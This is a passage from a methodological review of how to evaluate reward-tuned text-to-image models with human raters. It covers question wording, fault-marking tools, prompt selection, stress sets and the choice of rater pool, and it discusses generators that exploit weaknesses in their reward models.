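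The study tested Adv-GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which the reward changes during training. When the reward is PickScore and the generated images begin to outscore a set of high-quality reference images, the method retrains PickScore to rate the reference images higher. This makes it harder for the generator to keep exploiting the same flaw. A text-recognition reward can't be retrained this way, so Mao and colleagues supplemented it with a score for similarity to a reference image. They also tried a reward built on DINO, a general-purpose vision network, with a small classifier that learned to tell reference images from generated ones. They used Stable Diffusion 3 as the base model and compared Adv-GRPO with Flow-GRPO.

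The study reports these human results for Adv-GRPO:

| Reward for Adv-GRPO | Opponent | Human result |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | Flow-GRPO with PickScore | 70.0% win rate on quality |
| PickScore | Base model | 72.6% on aesthetics, but worse on quality |
| Text recognition | Flow-GRPO with text recognition | 85.3% on aesthetics |
| Text recognition | Base model | 77.6% on faithfulness, but slightly worse on aesthetics |
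| DINO | Base model | 72.4% on aesthetics, and better on the other two |
| DINO | Flow-GRPO with DINO similarity | 75.2% on aesthetics, 66.3% on quality |
| DINO | Flow-GRPO with PickScore | 93.5% on quality |

The automatic scores did not show these differences between Adv-GRPO and Flow-GRPO. After training on PickScore, the two methods had almost the same PickScore (22.78 and 22.82, against 21.70 for the base model). After training on text recognition, both had a text accuracy of 0.91.

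In the second row, people found the tuned images more attractive than the base model's, but worse in fidelity and structure. Aesthetic quality and artifacts need separate questions because a question about visual appeal alone would have missed this decline. Flow-GRPO trained on PickScore also fell below the base model on quality.

The exact percentages should be read with some caution. The main text reports 12,000 judgments from 12 experts, while the appendix describes 100 questions with three experts each, or 300 judgments. The introduction gives 70.0% as the result for aesthetics, but the abstract and the results section give it as the result for quality. The abstract also puts the 70.0% for quality next to 72.4% for aesthetics, although the two figures come from different rewards and different opponents. A study with three questions and several opponents will almost always produce some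 favourable number. A team should therefore choose the main question before the study and report the answers to all three for every opponent.

### Wording the questions

Even separate questions help little if raters interpret them differently. Otani and colleagues tested this on the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk with 200 caption-image pairs, half with real photographs and half with images generated by Stable Diffusion. In one version, workers rated each image on a five-point scale with generic labels. In the other, the faithfulness labels stated more precisely how much of the text the image matched, and the fidelity question asked whether the image looked AI-generated or real.

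They measured inter-rater agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The more specific version raised alpha from 0.07 to 0.26 for faithfulness and from 0.18 to 0.39 for fidelity. Agreement was still low, though stricter selection of workers raised it further.

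The faithfulness result is clearer evidence of the labels' effect than the fidelity result, because the fidelity question itself also changed, from general quality to whether the image looked real. The choice of images may also have raised alpha, which tends to be higher when the images differ a lot. Half of these were real photographs. When Otani and colleagues later used the specific questions on DrawBench, a set of difficult prompts, all the images were generated, and alpha was only 0.13 for fidelity and 0.19 for faithfulness. They attribute the drop to the harder prompts, which is plausible, but the lack of real photographs probably contributed too. A comparison between a tuned model and its base model is closer to the DrawBench test, because every image is generated.

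Asking whether an image looks real also doesn't suit many prompts. A watercolour can be good without looking like a photograph, and its faults may have nothing to do with realism. It is better to ask raters about visible faults and tell them not to count a style the prompt requests as a fault.

The same approach suits side-by-side questions, although Otani and colleagues tested only ratings of single images. "Which image is better aligned?" uses a term most raters don't know, and "Which image has higher quality?" could refer to sharpness, beauty, realism or anatomy. "Which image shows more of what the description asks for?" is less ambiguous.

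### Marking faults instead of scoring them

For artifacts, the response format may matter more than the wording of the question. On a scale from 1 to 5, raters must decide how much one bad hand should count against an otherwise good picture, so two raters can see the same fault but choose different scores.

Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared such a scale with a digital brush. They used three general-purpose models to generate images from 30 prompts, chosen because they often lead to artifacts. Six annotators with postgraduate degrees in computer vision or machine learning rated each image from 1 to 5 and painted over every region they considered an artifact. The share of painted pixels became the image's artifact score. Alpha was 0.39 for the scale (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.50) and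 0.82 for the brush (0.56 to 0.89).

This is good evidence that people agree more about where faults are than about what score they deserve. A second result in the study is less convincing. Eldesokey and colleagues called a disagreement extreme when two annotators' scores for an image differed by at least 40% of the scoring range. The rate of extreme disagreement was 62.2% for the scale and zero for the brush. On a five-point scale, a difference of two points is enough. With the brush, one annotator would have to paint more than the other by at least 40% of the picture's area, which will almost never happen when the faults are small.

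The painted area is also a poor measure of how serious a fault is. In an image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, an extra finger of 30 × 100 pixels covers about 0.3% of the picture. When Eldesokey and colleagues evaluated four models with the brush, all four scored between 0.995 and 0.998 out of 1. They suggest that recent models have largely overcome low-level artifacts. The scores may also be high because small faults barely lower them, even faults that ruin a picture for the viewer.

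For a reward-tuned model, it is better to keep the brush but count the results differently. The main figures could be the share of images with at least one marked fault and the number of faults per image. Raters should also say whether each fault is obvious or only visible up close. They need a separate button for faults that cover the whole picture, because they can't sensibly circle the fine grain or repeated texture that reward fine-tuning often produces. The brush also can't mark missing objects or missing parts of objects, which Eldesokey and colleagues list as failures that their method doesn't fully capture.

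To evaluate lettering, annotators in the same study judged each requested word and marked any extra text in the gaps between words. The score is the number of correct words minus the number of gaps with extra text, divided by the number of requested words, with a minimum of zero. If a sign shows all three words of "OPEN 24 HOURS" correctly but adds a garbled fourth, the score is (3 − 1)/3, or 0.67. Alpha was 0.63 for a yes-or-no question about the whole text, 0.81 for a five-point scale and 0.89 for the word-by-word method. The confidence intervals for the last two overlap, so the word-by-word method's advantage over the scale is less certain. Marking the gaps is especially useful for a model tuned on text recognition, because that reward does not penalize extra text around the right string.

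Some prompts require knowledge that raters may lack. When Eldesokey and colleagues asked about landmarks, artistic styles and named characters or products, annotators answered "unsure" 63% of the time. With three reference images next to the question, the rate fell to 2.5%. Reference images would help raters check whether a tuned model still produces the style named in the prompt or has drifted toward its own.

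For aesthetic quality, Eldesokey and colleagues kept the five-point scale. Raters have no region to mark or list to check when they judge aesthetics, and their tastes differ. Asking them to choose between side-by-side images from the tuned and base models is usually the simplest way to compare the two models' aesthetic quality.

### Whether raters can keep the questions apart

Asking separate questions only helps if raters judge each quality independently. A good general impression can raise ratings of unrelated specific qualities, which psychologists call the "halo effect". The face rankings that Mannering and colleagues collected showed a similar effect. A rater could likewise overrate the faithfulness of a beautiful image.

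The human results suggest that raters can separate the questions to some extent. In the TextNorm study, votes on faithfulness and quality moved in opposite directions after reinforcement learning. In the study by Mao and colleagues, the PickScore-tuned model beat the base model on aesthetics but lost to it on quality. If one general impression had determined every answer (a halo effect), the answers would have moved together. A halo effect is harder to rule out when a model improves on everything, as with the DINO reward, especially since the experts answered all three questions about the same pair.

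Control pairs can measure how much raters' judgments of one quality influence their answers about another. One kind pairs an attractive image that lacks a requested object with a plain image that contains everything requested. Careful raters should choose the first for looks and the second for faithfulness. Another kind pairs two images that match the prompt completely but differ in looks. If the prettier image wins many more votes for faithfulness than the plainer one, raters are partly judging looks when asked about faithfulness.

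Several precautions reduce the problem. Hiding the prompt while raters judge aesthetic quality stops them from thinking about faithfulness. Asking about individual parts of the prompt, rather than which image is more faithful, leaves less room for a general impression to affect the answer. Giving each question to a different group of raters prevents one answer from influencing the next, but it requires more people, and a beautiful image can still sway the group judging faithfulness.

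### Question order and the case for an overall question

An earlier question can change how raters answer a later one. Raters who have just looked for malformed hands may give them more weight in an overall judgment than an ordinary user would, while raters who first pick a favourite may then defend that choice in their detailed answers. There is little direct evidence about which effect is stronger for generated images, so any recommendation about question order rests partly on judgment.

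It is usually better to ask for the overall preference first, because the answer is then closer to an ordinary user's reaction. The software should then lock the answer. A larger study can test the effect of order by giving half the raters the detailed questions first. If the tuned model's overall win rate is clearly lower in that half, its images probably contain damage that people dislike once they see it but often overlook when the overall question comes first.

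Despite this weakness, the overall question is worth keeping, because the detailed answers don't show how much each quality matters. A tuned model that wins 70% of votes on looks but only 40% on faithfulness could be better for people who want wallpaper and worse for people who illustrate instructions. Answers to the overall question show how raters weigh the two qualities for the prompts in the test. They can also reflect problems that no detailed question covers, such as a face with an unsettling expression.

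However, a team should not accept a tuned model on the overall answer alone. Before collecting votes, it can set a condition such as "the tuned model must win overall and must not be clearly worse than the base model on faithfulness or artifacts". The late checkpoint in the invented example at the start of this section would meet the first part of that condition but fail the second.

### A model question sheet

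This sheet is for comparing a tuned model with its base model. Each row is a separate screen, and raters can't return to an earlier one.

| Screen | What the rater sees | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Overall preference | Prompt and both images | Which image would you rather have for this description? | Left, right, no preference |
| 2. Aesthetic quality | Both images, no prompt | Which image looks better, whatever it is meant to show? | Left, right, no difference |
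| 3. Prompt faithfulness | Prompt and both images | Ignore how good the images look. Which one shows more of what the description asks for? | Left, right, no difference |
| 4. Prompt details | Prompt and one image at a time | Does the image show each of these? (A list of the requested objects, numbers, colours, positions and styles) | Yes, no or can't tell for each item |
| 5. Artifacts | Prompt and one image at a time | Paint over every place where something looks broken or wrongly formed. Is each fault obvious, or only visible up close? | Painted areas with a severity for each, "affects the whole image", "none found" |
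| 6. Lettering, if the prompt asks for it | Prompt and one image at a time | Is each requested word correct? Is there any extra text? | Correct, wrong or missing for each word; extra text marked in the gaps |

The instructions should settle the most likely borderline cases, preferably with example images:

- A missing object counts against faithfulness. An object that is present but malformed is an artifact.
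- A strange feature is not an artifact if the description asks for it. A six-fingered alien may have six fingers.
- Strong colours or dramatic lighting are a matter of looks, unless the description asks for something else. Grain or a repeated pattern over the whole picture is an artifact.
- A misspelt word belongs on the lettering screen. Letters with broken or melted shapes are also artifacts.

Screens 4 to 6 take the most time because raters inspect each image separately. A team with a small budget can limit them to a random subset of the prompts, as long as it draws the subset before anyone sees the images.

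## Choosing the prompts

The same models and questions can give different results on different prompts. A model tuned to write legible signs may beat its base model on prompts that ask for a sign and lose on a prompt for an empty beach. Raters can only see the kinds of damage that appear in images made from the chosen prompts.

### The prompt sets in use

Researchers wrote some of the common prompt sets to test particular abilities and collected others from people who use image generators. In the table, the GenEval and text-rendering sizes are for the versions that Wang and colleagues used. The DiffusionDB size is the number of prompts that Zhang and colleagues held out for testing from a set of 1.5 million.

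| Prompt set | Test prompts | Origin | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrawBench | 200 | Written alongside a new generator, for side-by-side comparisons | Difficult requests in 11 categories |
| PartiPrompts | About 1,600 | Written alongside another generator | A wide range of subjects and difficulties |
| GenEval | 2,212 | Short sentences in a fixed form | Objects, numbers, colours and positions |
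| Text rendering | 1,024 | Scene descriptions with the wanted words in quotation marks | Lettering |
| DiffusionDB | 2,000 | Real users of image generators | What those users typically ask for |
| Arena validation set | 1,000 | Users of the public leaderboard, after filtering | Detailed everyday requests |
| Gecko | About 2,000 | Half from older collections, half written for 12 skills | Prompt faithfulness, skill by skill |

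The wording of a prompt set limits what it can test. A typical GenEval prompt is "a photo of a laptop below a sports ball". It is easy to check whether an image matches such a prompt, but these prompts ask for photographs, so a model that had lost the ability to imitate a woodcut could still get a perfect score.

HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic, the datasets of human preferences used to train HPSv2 and PickScore, include test prompts. These suit a general check of whether people like the images. But they are a fairly easy test for a model tuned on either of those rewards, because the reward model was trained on similar prompts and is probably most accurate on them.

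Recent studies don't share a standard set of prompts, so their win rates can't be compared with each other. Kang and colleagues reported automatic win rates on PartiPrompts, while Xu and colleagues gave their raters images from a pool of only 30 prompts. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) had AI judges compare tuned models with their base models on the Arena validation set, and also used 791 prompts from the public benchmark MMRB2.

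### How the test prompts relate to the training prompts

A test can use the prompts the model was trained on, new prompts of the same kind, or prompts of another kind. Studies often don't state explicitly which they used, although the choice strongly affects what the result means.

Some early reinforcement-learning work trained on very few prompts. Zhang and colleagues note that DPOK used a single prompt per model, and that DDPO used prompts made from 45 animals and three activities. Rating images for the training prompts shows the effect of the reward where it should be strongest. If people prefer the base model even on those prompts, the reward has clearly failed. A preference for the fine-tuned model is much weaker evidence of success, because the improvement may not carry over to other prompts.

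New prompts of the same kind can reveal this sort of memorization. Zhang and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on prompts that name two objects, such as "an apple next to an avocado", with an object detector's confidence as the reward. They used 450 kinds of object for training and kept 82 for testing. The detector's average score rose from 0.094 to 0.221 for the training objects and from 0.102 to 0.231 for the test objects, so the model had not simply memorized the objects. But the test prompts had the same form as the training prompts, and the images were scored with the same kind of detector check as in training, so images that suit the detector but look worse to people would score well on both sets of objects.

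This kind of test also misses any unwanted behavior that happens to suit the prompts. Every prompt in the text-rendering set asks for lettering, so a model that puts lettering into all its images, whatever the request, will do well on the 1,024 test prompts, just as it did on the 19,653 training prompts. Wang and colleagues asked people to vote only on text-rendering images. The votes revealed the damage to those images, but they can't show whether the model also adds words to a landscape.

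Prompts of another kind are the best way to find such side effects. Zhang and colleagues trained on DiffusionDB prompts with ImageReward as the reward, then had people rate images for 300 prompts from DiffusionDB and 100 from PartiPrompts. On both sets, raters preferred their model to every other model in the comparison. The rise in ImageReward was smaller on the unfamiliar set, however:

| Method | Rise over the base model on DiffusionDB | Rise on PartiPrompts | Share kept |
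|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 0.675 | 0.317 | 47% |
| ReFL (gradient method) | 1.120 | 0.418 | 37% |
| DRaFT (gradient method) | 0.648 | 0.218 | 34% |
| Reward-weighted training | 0.268 | 0.210 | 78% |

The last method trains on the base model's own images and gives more weight to those with a high reward. Its gain was small, but most of it carried over to PartiPrompts. This fits the idea that stronger optimization adapts a model more closely to its training prompts, but doesn't prove it. The base model already scored higher on PartiPrompts (0.414 against 0.170), so it may have had less room to improve there. The human ratings on PartiPrompts matter because a smaller gain in reward doesn't mean that fine-tuning damaged the model.

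The same study found that tuned models got worse at some tasks outside their training. When one version was tuned only to vary the skin tones of the people it drew, its ImageReward fell from 0.273 to 0.093 and its object score from 0.098 to 0.076. The version tuned on ImageReward drew less varied skin tones, and the measure of imbalance rose from 0.567 to 0.659 (0 would mean equal shares of the four tones). Raters who see one pair of images per prompt would almost certainly miss this change in skin tones. To notice it, they would need to see many images together for an open prompt such as "a portrait of a dentist".

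The test for a model tuned on text rendering should include ordinary user prompts that don't mention text, and prompts for scenes where words are plausible but unrequested, such as a row of shops or a shelf of books. It should also include new text prompts to confirm that the lettering improved.

Keeping training and test prompts separate takes some care when both have a fixed form. With 50,000 GenEval-type training prompts, a test prompt may differ from one of them only in the colour of an umbrella. The experimenter can use software to find such near-copies, then remove them or report their results separately.

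### What filtering leaves out

Prompts from real users can help make a test representative. Researchers filter them first, because some ask for changes to a picture the generator can't see and others don't ask for a picture at all. The choice of filter affects which users the test represents.

Ban and colleagues, most of whom work for the company behind the Arena leaderboard, started with prompts that visitors had typed on the site. They used a language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, to give each prompt a yes or no. A prompt passed only if it described a single image, consisted mostly of visual description, didn't depend on another picture or an obscure name, was in fluent English and had enough detail for a vivid image. This left 10,000 prompts for training and 1,000 for validation.

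Filtering the training prompts made sense. In an early test, a model trained on 100,000 unfiltered prompts did 3.6 percentage points worse than one trained on the 10,000 filtered prompts. The two sets also differed in size, so the filter may not explain the whole gap, but vague prompts plausibly make the reward noisy. However, the validation prompts went through the same filter, and an evaluation should include the requests a model handles badly.

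Short prompts are probably the most serious omission. A prompt like "a lighthouse" leaves the style, colours and composition to the model, so its default tendencies are easiest to see. A model that has drifted toward glossy photographs will keep producing glossy lighthouses. Ban and colleagues also had a language model expand every prompt before generation, so even the short prompts that passed the filter, such as "cat in red moccasins", would have reached the generator as longer descriptions.

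Without obscure names in the prompts, an evaluation can't show whether fine-tuning has erased rarer knowledge. The base model may be able to draw a particular regional dish or imitate a minor illustrator's style, and the tuned model may replace it with something generic. Similarly, a reward model trained mainly on English may not help preserve the generator's ability to follow prompts in Polish or Hindi, and an English test set wouldn't reveal the loss.

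The filter's instructions also exclude requests for logos, slides and marketing material, where bad lettering is especially annoying. The filter missed at least one such request, since one of the study's evaluation prompts is for the logo of a YouTube channel, but these requests are still likely to be rarer in the validation set than on the site.

Ban and colleagues also used the 1,000 validation prompts to choose checkpoints, which makes the results on those prompts somewhat optimistic. For each training run, they compared five checkpoints with the base model and reported the best one. They then tested the chosen checkpoints on the 791 MMRB2 prompts, which they had not used for training or selection. The final model's win rate against the base model fell from 66.0% to 60.1%. Two experimental versions fell to the base model's level or below it, one from 60.5% to 49.9% and the other from 52.6%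 to 46.7%. The judge was an AI model, not a person, but the drops show that a modest lead on one set of prompts can disappear on another.

Ban and colleagues suggest that the gains shrank because the MMRB2 prompts are simpler and put less weight on following complex instructions. A version trained on human preference alone did slightly better on the simpler prompts (52.7%) than on the Arena ones (50.7%), which supports their explanation. Picking the best of five checkpoints on the first set probably also contributed to the drop.

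It is better to filter training and test prompts separately. For the test, the experimenter can draw a random sample of user prompts and remove only those that are unsafe or can't be turned into an image, such as editing requests. Prompts in languages the raters don't know can go to raters who do. The experimenter should report how many prompts they removed and why, and should use a separate set of prompts to choose the checkpoint.

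### Ambiguous prompts and long prompts

The Gecko study (Wiles et al., 2024) provides the clearest evidence that the choice of prompts can change how people rank models. It tested older generators, but the problem remains. The study used two sets of about 1,000 prompts each. The first was sampled from ten existing collections. The researchers and a language model wrote the second to cover 12 skills, such as counting, colour and lettering, which were divided into 36 narrower skills.

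In all three formats that rated single images, SDXL had the highest average rating on the first set and Muse had the highest on the second. The change was larger for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest model. When annotators marked each word of the prompt, it scored 0.86 on the first set, just behind SDXL's 0.87, but only 0.61 on the second, where it came last by a wide margin. A team that used only the first set could easily have concluded that Stable Diffusion 1.5 was nearly the best model.

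Part of this change in ranking was noise. Wiles and colleagues tested the differences for statistical significance and found Muse and SDXL about level on the first set. They also repeated the ratings with TIFA160, a set of 160 prompts, and found fewer clear differences between the models. They attribute this to weak prompts, though a set that small would separate fewer models even with excellent prompts.

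Raters also disagree more on some prompts than on others. Prompts with high agreement were short and concrete, such as "a green boat" or "five cats". Prompts with low agreement tended to be long, or to contain a subjective idea ("a futuristic sculpture") or a name the rater might not know ("a bottle of Irn-Bru", a Scottish soft drink). In the first set, high-agreement prompts averaged 54 characters and low-agreement prompts 173. In the second, the averages were 21 and 82.

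Wiles and colleagues then kept only the "reliable" prompts, on which annotators had mostly agreed for every model and format. This left 531 prompts from the first set and 725 from the second. They had not used side-by-side comparisons for the selection. Inter-rater agreement in those comparisons rose only slightly on the first set, from an alpha of 0.45 to 0.47. On the second set, it rose from 0.49 to 0.54 according to the main text, but the values listed for individual pairs of models average 0.55 and 0.62. All the annotation formats ranked the models the same way on the reliable prompts from the second set.

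Dropping ambiguous prompts can hide the damage that reward tuning does to a model. Long prompts and requests for unusual styles can reveal this damage, because the model may leave out details or revert to its own style. If evaluators remove these prompts because raters disagree about them, the remaining set will favour any model that makes attractive pictures of simple things. It is usually better to fix a prompt than to delete it. "A futuristic sculpture" can become "a sculpture of three interlocking steel rings", and if a prompt names a soft drink that raters may not recognise, they can get a reference picture. Evaluators can keep prompts that are open to interpretation for the overall preference question, and ask the faithfulness question only about prompts with a checkable request.

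Another reason to include long prompts is that held-out rewards are almost useless for checking faithfulness on them. In *TIT-Score*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 200 prompts averaging over 250 words, which a language model expanded from short themes and people then edited. Fifteen annotators compared images from 13 generators and chose the one that followed the prompt better, which gave 12,832 comparisons without a tie. HPSv2.1 agreed with the annotators in 49.3% of these, PickScore in 49.4% and ImageReward in 50.8%, all close to the 50% expected by chance.

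The comparison is slightly unfair because the rewards also measure looks, while the annotators judged only faithfulness. But HPSv2.1 and PickScore are likely to have trouble with long prompts anyway, because both are based on CLIP, which can process only the first 77 tokens (words or parts of words) of a prompt and so misses most of a 250-word description. These scores therefore can't detect whether fine-tuning has made a generator ignore the second half of long prompts. That requires human raters or a different kind of automatic check.

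### Building a stress set

A random sample of user prompts may contain very few that trigger a particular failure. A stress set is a collection of prompts written to trigger failures the team already suspects. These suspicions can come from known gaps in the reward, earlier studies or images the model made during training.

The most useful stress prompts make a request that conflicts with the model's suspected habit. Ban and colleagues report several examples. One of their tuned models wrote garbled words on a napkin although the prompt hadn't asked for any text. Given a prompt for the storybook style of the illustrator Elsa Beskow, it produced something closer to a photograph. When a prompt asked for toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, a model trained with an earlier method added a solid wooden horse on the table.

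These invented prompts cover the failures described so far:

| Suspected failure | Example prompt | Damage to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Drift toward photographs | A fox in a snowy garden, as a flat linocut print in two colours | Realistic fur, photographic light, blurred background |
| Added decoration | One white teacup on a plain white background | Flowers, a patterned table, a second object |
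| Wrong number | Exactly five green apples in a row on a wooden bench | Four or six apples, or apples that merge |
| Unrequested lettering | A folded paper napkin beside a cup of coffee | Words or letter-like marks |
| Oversized lettering | A wide valley with a small, distant road sign that reads "Ford" | A huge sign, or flat text pasted over the scene |
| Oversaturated colour | A fishing harbour on an overcast morning, in muted greys and browns | An orange sky, glowing lights, strong blues |
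| Prettier faces | A tired man of about sixty with a plain face and uneven skin | A younger, smoother or more handsome face |

Whether an addition counts as damage depends on the prompt. Flowers around a cat may be welcome if the user typed only "a cat", but they are an error if the user asked for a plain background. Ban and colleagues used a language model to sort prompts by how much freedom they leave. It labelled 3,140 of the 10,000 training prompts as strict, including "top down pixel trader space ship with no background". Two authors checked 400 labels and agreed with the model on whether the prompt was strict in 89.5% of cases. A stress prompt should be explicit enough to leave no doubt about whether an addition counts as damage.

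Pairing each stress prompt with a neutral version helps, such as "a fishing harbour on an overcast morning" without the request for muted colours. If the tuned model wins on the neutral version but loses on the stress prompt, the colour request probably caused the loss. If it loses on both, it may draw harbours badly. Each failure still needs several prompts, because the model might lose on a single one for an unrelated reason.

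The base model must meet the request at least some of the time. If neither model can ever draw five apples, a prompt asking for them can't show that fine-tuning made counting worse. The experimenter can try out the prompts on the base model first, but must use new seeds for the test. Reusing the trial images would favour the base model, because the experimenter would have kept the prompts for which those images happened to succeed.

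Prompt rewriting can spoil a stress set without anyone noticing. Under the official rewriting instructions for FLUX.2, one of the generators that Ban and colleagues tuned, the language model must supply explicit wording for any object that would carry text in real life, such as a sign or a label. A prompt for a quiet street may then reach the generator with three shop names added. It is safest to turn rewriting off for prompts that test for unrequested lettering, or at least to read the rewritten versions.

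Results on the stress set must be reported separately from those on the representative set, because the combined win rate depends on how many stress prompts the evaluators chose to write. Suppose a tuned model wins 60% of comparisons on 300 representative prompts and 30% on 100 stress prompts. The combined win rate is 52.5%, which looks like a small improvement. With 300 stress prompts and the same win rates on each set, the combined rate would be 45%, and the model would seem worse than its base.

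The stress prompts also become less useful once a team trains against the failures they test. Ban and colleagues later added automatic detectors for garbled text and photographic drift to their training. After that, prompts about napkins and storybook styles are closer to training prompts, so a fair test needs new ones, preferably written by someone who didn't design the detectors.

A tuned model can do poorly on the stress set and still be better for most users. If 5% of real requests resemble the stress prompts, and the tuned model wins 30% of those and 60% of the rest, its overall win rate is 58.5%. The problem would barely show in a representative test, even though people who ask for a plain background or muted colours would usually get a better image from the base model.

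## Choosing who judges: crowd workers, trained raters, authors, public voters or AI judges

A prompt for a fishing harbour in muted greys can expose an oversaturated model only if the rater reads the word "muted" and checks the picture against it, which not all raters will do. The choice of judge therefore affects which kinds of damage a study can find, as well as how much it costs.

### Crowd workers

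Crowdsourcing platforms are a cheap way to collect many human judgments. Otani and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk $0.05 to rate one image for fidelity and prompt faithfulness. They collected 15,000 ratings in 30 hours, for $750 plus any platform fees. The median task took 18 seconds, so a typical worker earned about $10 an hour.

The quality of the ratings depends heavily on which workers can take the task. In a pilot, Otani and colleagues gave their more specific questions, with the same mix of half real photographs and half generated images, to four groups of workers on the same day. Three workers rated each image. An experience filter required more than 5,000 completed tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%, a location filter admitted only workers in five English-speaking countries, and a skill filter tested workers with three simple questions. Master workers, whom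 Amazon selects for good performance, did not have to pass any of these filters.

| Workers admitted | Agreement on fidelity (alpha) | Agreement on faithfulness (alpha) | Median time per task | Fidelity score, generated images | Fidelity score, real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience filter | 0.11 | 0.10 | 12 s | 3.81 | 4.78 |
| Experience and location | 0.39 | 0.26 | 16 s | 2.83 | 4.43 |
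| Experience, location and skill | 0.37 | 0.40 | 20 s | 2.71 | 4.32 |
| Master workers | 0.53 | 0.44 | 25 s | 2.65 | 4.58 |

The fidelity question was about whether an image looked real, so the answers can be checked against which images were real photographs. Masters scored the generated images 1.16 points lower than workers who passed only the experience filter did, but the real photographs only 0.20 points lower, so they were better at telling the two apart and not just stricter. Masters scored real photographs 1.93 points above generated images, while the other workers scored them only 0.97 points above, about half the difference.

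Each group contained different people, and Otani and colleagues report no confidence intervals for the agreement figures. The difference in fidelity agreement between 0.39 and 0.37 is probably noise, but the rise from 0.11 to 0.39 is hard to explain as noise. A high approval rate doesn't guarantee careful work.

The better filters also have drawbacks. Workers can fake their location with a VPN, and the skill test shrank the pool and slowed the work down. Master status exists only on Mechanical Turk, and its criteria are unclear.

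Paying a fixed amount per task also rewards haste. The pilot paid $0.04 per task, which comes to $12 an hour for someone who takes 12 seconds and $5.76 for someone who takes 25. Basing the payment on how long careful raters need is fairer.

Careless raters can reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose attentive raters prefer the tuned model's image 40% of the time, but 30% of the panel is careless. If the careless raters click at random, the tuned model's win rate is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 50% = 43%, so it still appears worse. If they always pick the more vivid image, and that image always comes from the tuned model, its win rate is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 100% = 58%, so it appears to be an improvement.

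Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, propose stricter checks for online studies. They study photographs subtly altered to fool image classifiers, but their checks also suit generated images. They criticise Otani and colleagues' protocol for lacking attention checks and for stating its entry requirements publicly, which encourages workers to misrepresent themselves. Their own protocol uses Prolific, a platform that can screen participants without revealing the criteria. An 18-minute session at £9 an hour costs £2.70 per participant before fees.

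Participants in that protocol must first pass a comprehension check and read five colour-blindness plates correctly. The colour test is especially useful for reward-tuned models because these models often oversaturate images. The test makes the panel slightly less representative of ordinary users, but more likely to notice a shift in colour.

### Quick judgments and glossy images

People who decide quickly may favour saturated, polished pictures. They can see colour at a glance, but they have to read the prompt to notice a missing object and look at the hand to notice a sixth finger.

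The evidence for this is thin. In the filter experiment, the fastest group gave generated images the highest fidelity scores. But the groups differed in more than speed, and raters were asked about realism, not gloss. A fair test would randomly assign similar raters to short or long viewing times and compare how often they pick the more saturated image. None of the studies described here did this.

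In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) asked more than 40 AI researchers to compare pairs of images from 14 open models, giving an overall rating and separate ratings for six qualities. The overall rating correlated strongly with every quality except object adherence (whether the requested objects are present), and aesthetics had one of the strongest correlations. This suggests that people may forgive a missing object if the picture is attractive, although the study doesn't show whether they would be less forgiving if they took longer.

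Until there is better evidence, a study should at least record how long each judgment takes. If the tuned model wins 65% of the quickest third of judgments and 50% of the slowest third, its lead may depend on first impressions. The slow judgments may also just come from harder pairs, so the study should compare fast and slow judgments of the same pairs.

### Trained raters and their instructions

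Trained raters cost more per hour, and someone has to write their guidelines, teach them the task and check their work. But they can learn to inspect hands, read lettering and apply the same rule to borderline cases. The brush and word-by-word methods described by Eldesokey and colleagues depend on such careful work.

It is less clear how much more experts notice when they only choose between images. Parthasarathy and colleagues compared the AI researchers' ratings with those of college students on a subset of the images. Correlations ranged from 0.75 to 0.88 depending on the quality rated, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, ranged from 0.34 to 0.70. The two groups' ratings had much in common, but a kappa of 0.34 is low enough to allow considerable disagreement.

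This is weak evidence for choosing between experts and a crowd. AI researchers may know how generators fail without being experts in anatomy or illustration, and college students are not typical crowd workers. The comparison also doesn't show which group was right when they disagreed. Even a perfect correlation could hide a difference in severity, because students might notice the same faults as researchers but consider them half as serious.

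The meaning of "expert" also varies widely. The supplement to *HPSv3* calls the people whose choices trained that reward model experts. They included students, freelancers, artists, teachers and engineers, and 89% were aged 18 to 40. Between 9 and 19 of them judged each image. In the supplement's two example tasks, raters took an average of 9.6 and 5.7 seconds, and the fastest rater in each took about one second.

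That adds up to roughly a minute and a half of labour per example, enough for one trained person to inspect both images closely. Many quick choices give a good estimate of which image is more popular, but a single close inspection is more likely to find a small fault.

High agreement does not guarantee accuracy either. In the second example, nearly all of the 19 raters mistook a real image for the synthetic one, yet the task received a confidence score of 0.95. *HPSv3* kept only comparisons with a confidence of at least 0.95 for this part of its training data. This removes noise, but probably also many pairs in which half the raters noticed a fault and the other half preferred the prettier picture. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs would learn little about faults that are easy to overlook.

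The short HPSv3 guideline instructs raters to choose the image they prefer, weighing fineness of detail, "chipping" (apparently a translation of a word for visible damage), text, artistry, aesthetics and other qualities. It also includes the instruction "do not only consider the text and image correlation" and tells raters to ignore image size. This is a reasonable way to collect general preferences, but the guideline doesn't define any of the qualities or specify how much a missing object should count.

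If a team tunes a generator on such a reward and then gives its evaluation raters the same guideline, the reward and the raters share an error, just as two related reward models can. For example, if the guideline gives too much weight to fine detail, the reward model learns that bias from the original raters' choices. Tuning can then raise the reward by adding detail, and the evaluation raters will count the extra detail as an improvement.

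Giving some raters the same instructions as the reward model's raters is still informative, as long as others answer separate questions about faithfulness and artifacts. If the first group prefers the base model even though the reward has risen, the generator has exploited the reward model's errors. If the first group prefers the tuned model but the second finds it worse, the problem is at least partly what the reward model's raters learned to value.

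### Authors as judges

Authors cost nothing extra to hire and know what kinds of faults to look for. Ban and colleagues examined 205 cases in which an early version of their tuned FLUX.2-dev had failed. They found garbled text and photographic drift, and later built detectors for both. A win rate alone would not have identified these faults.

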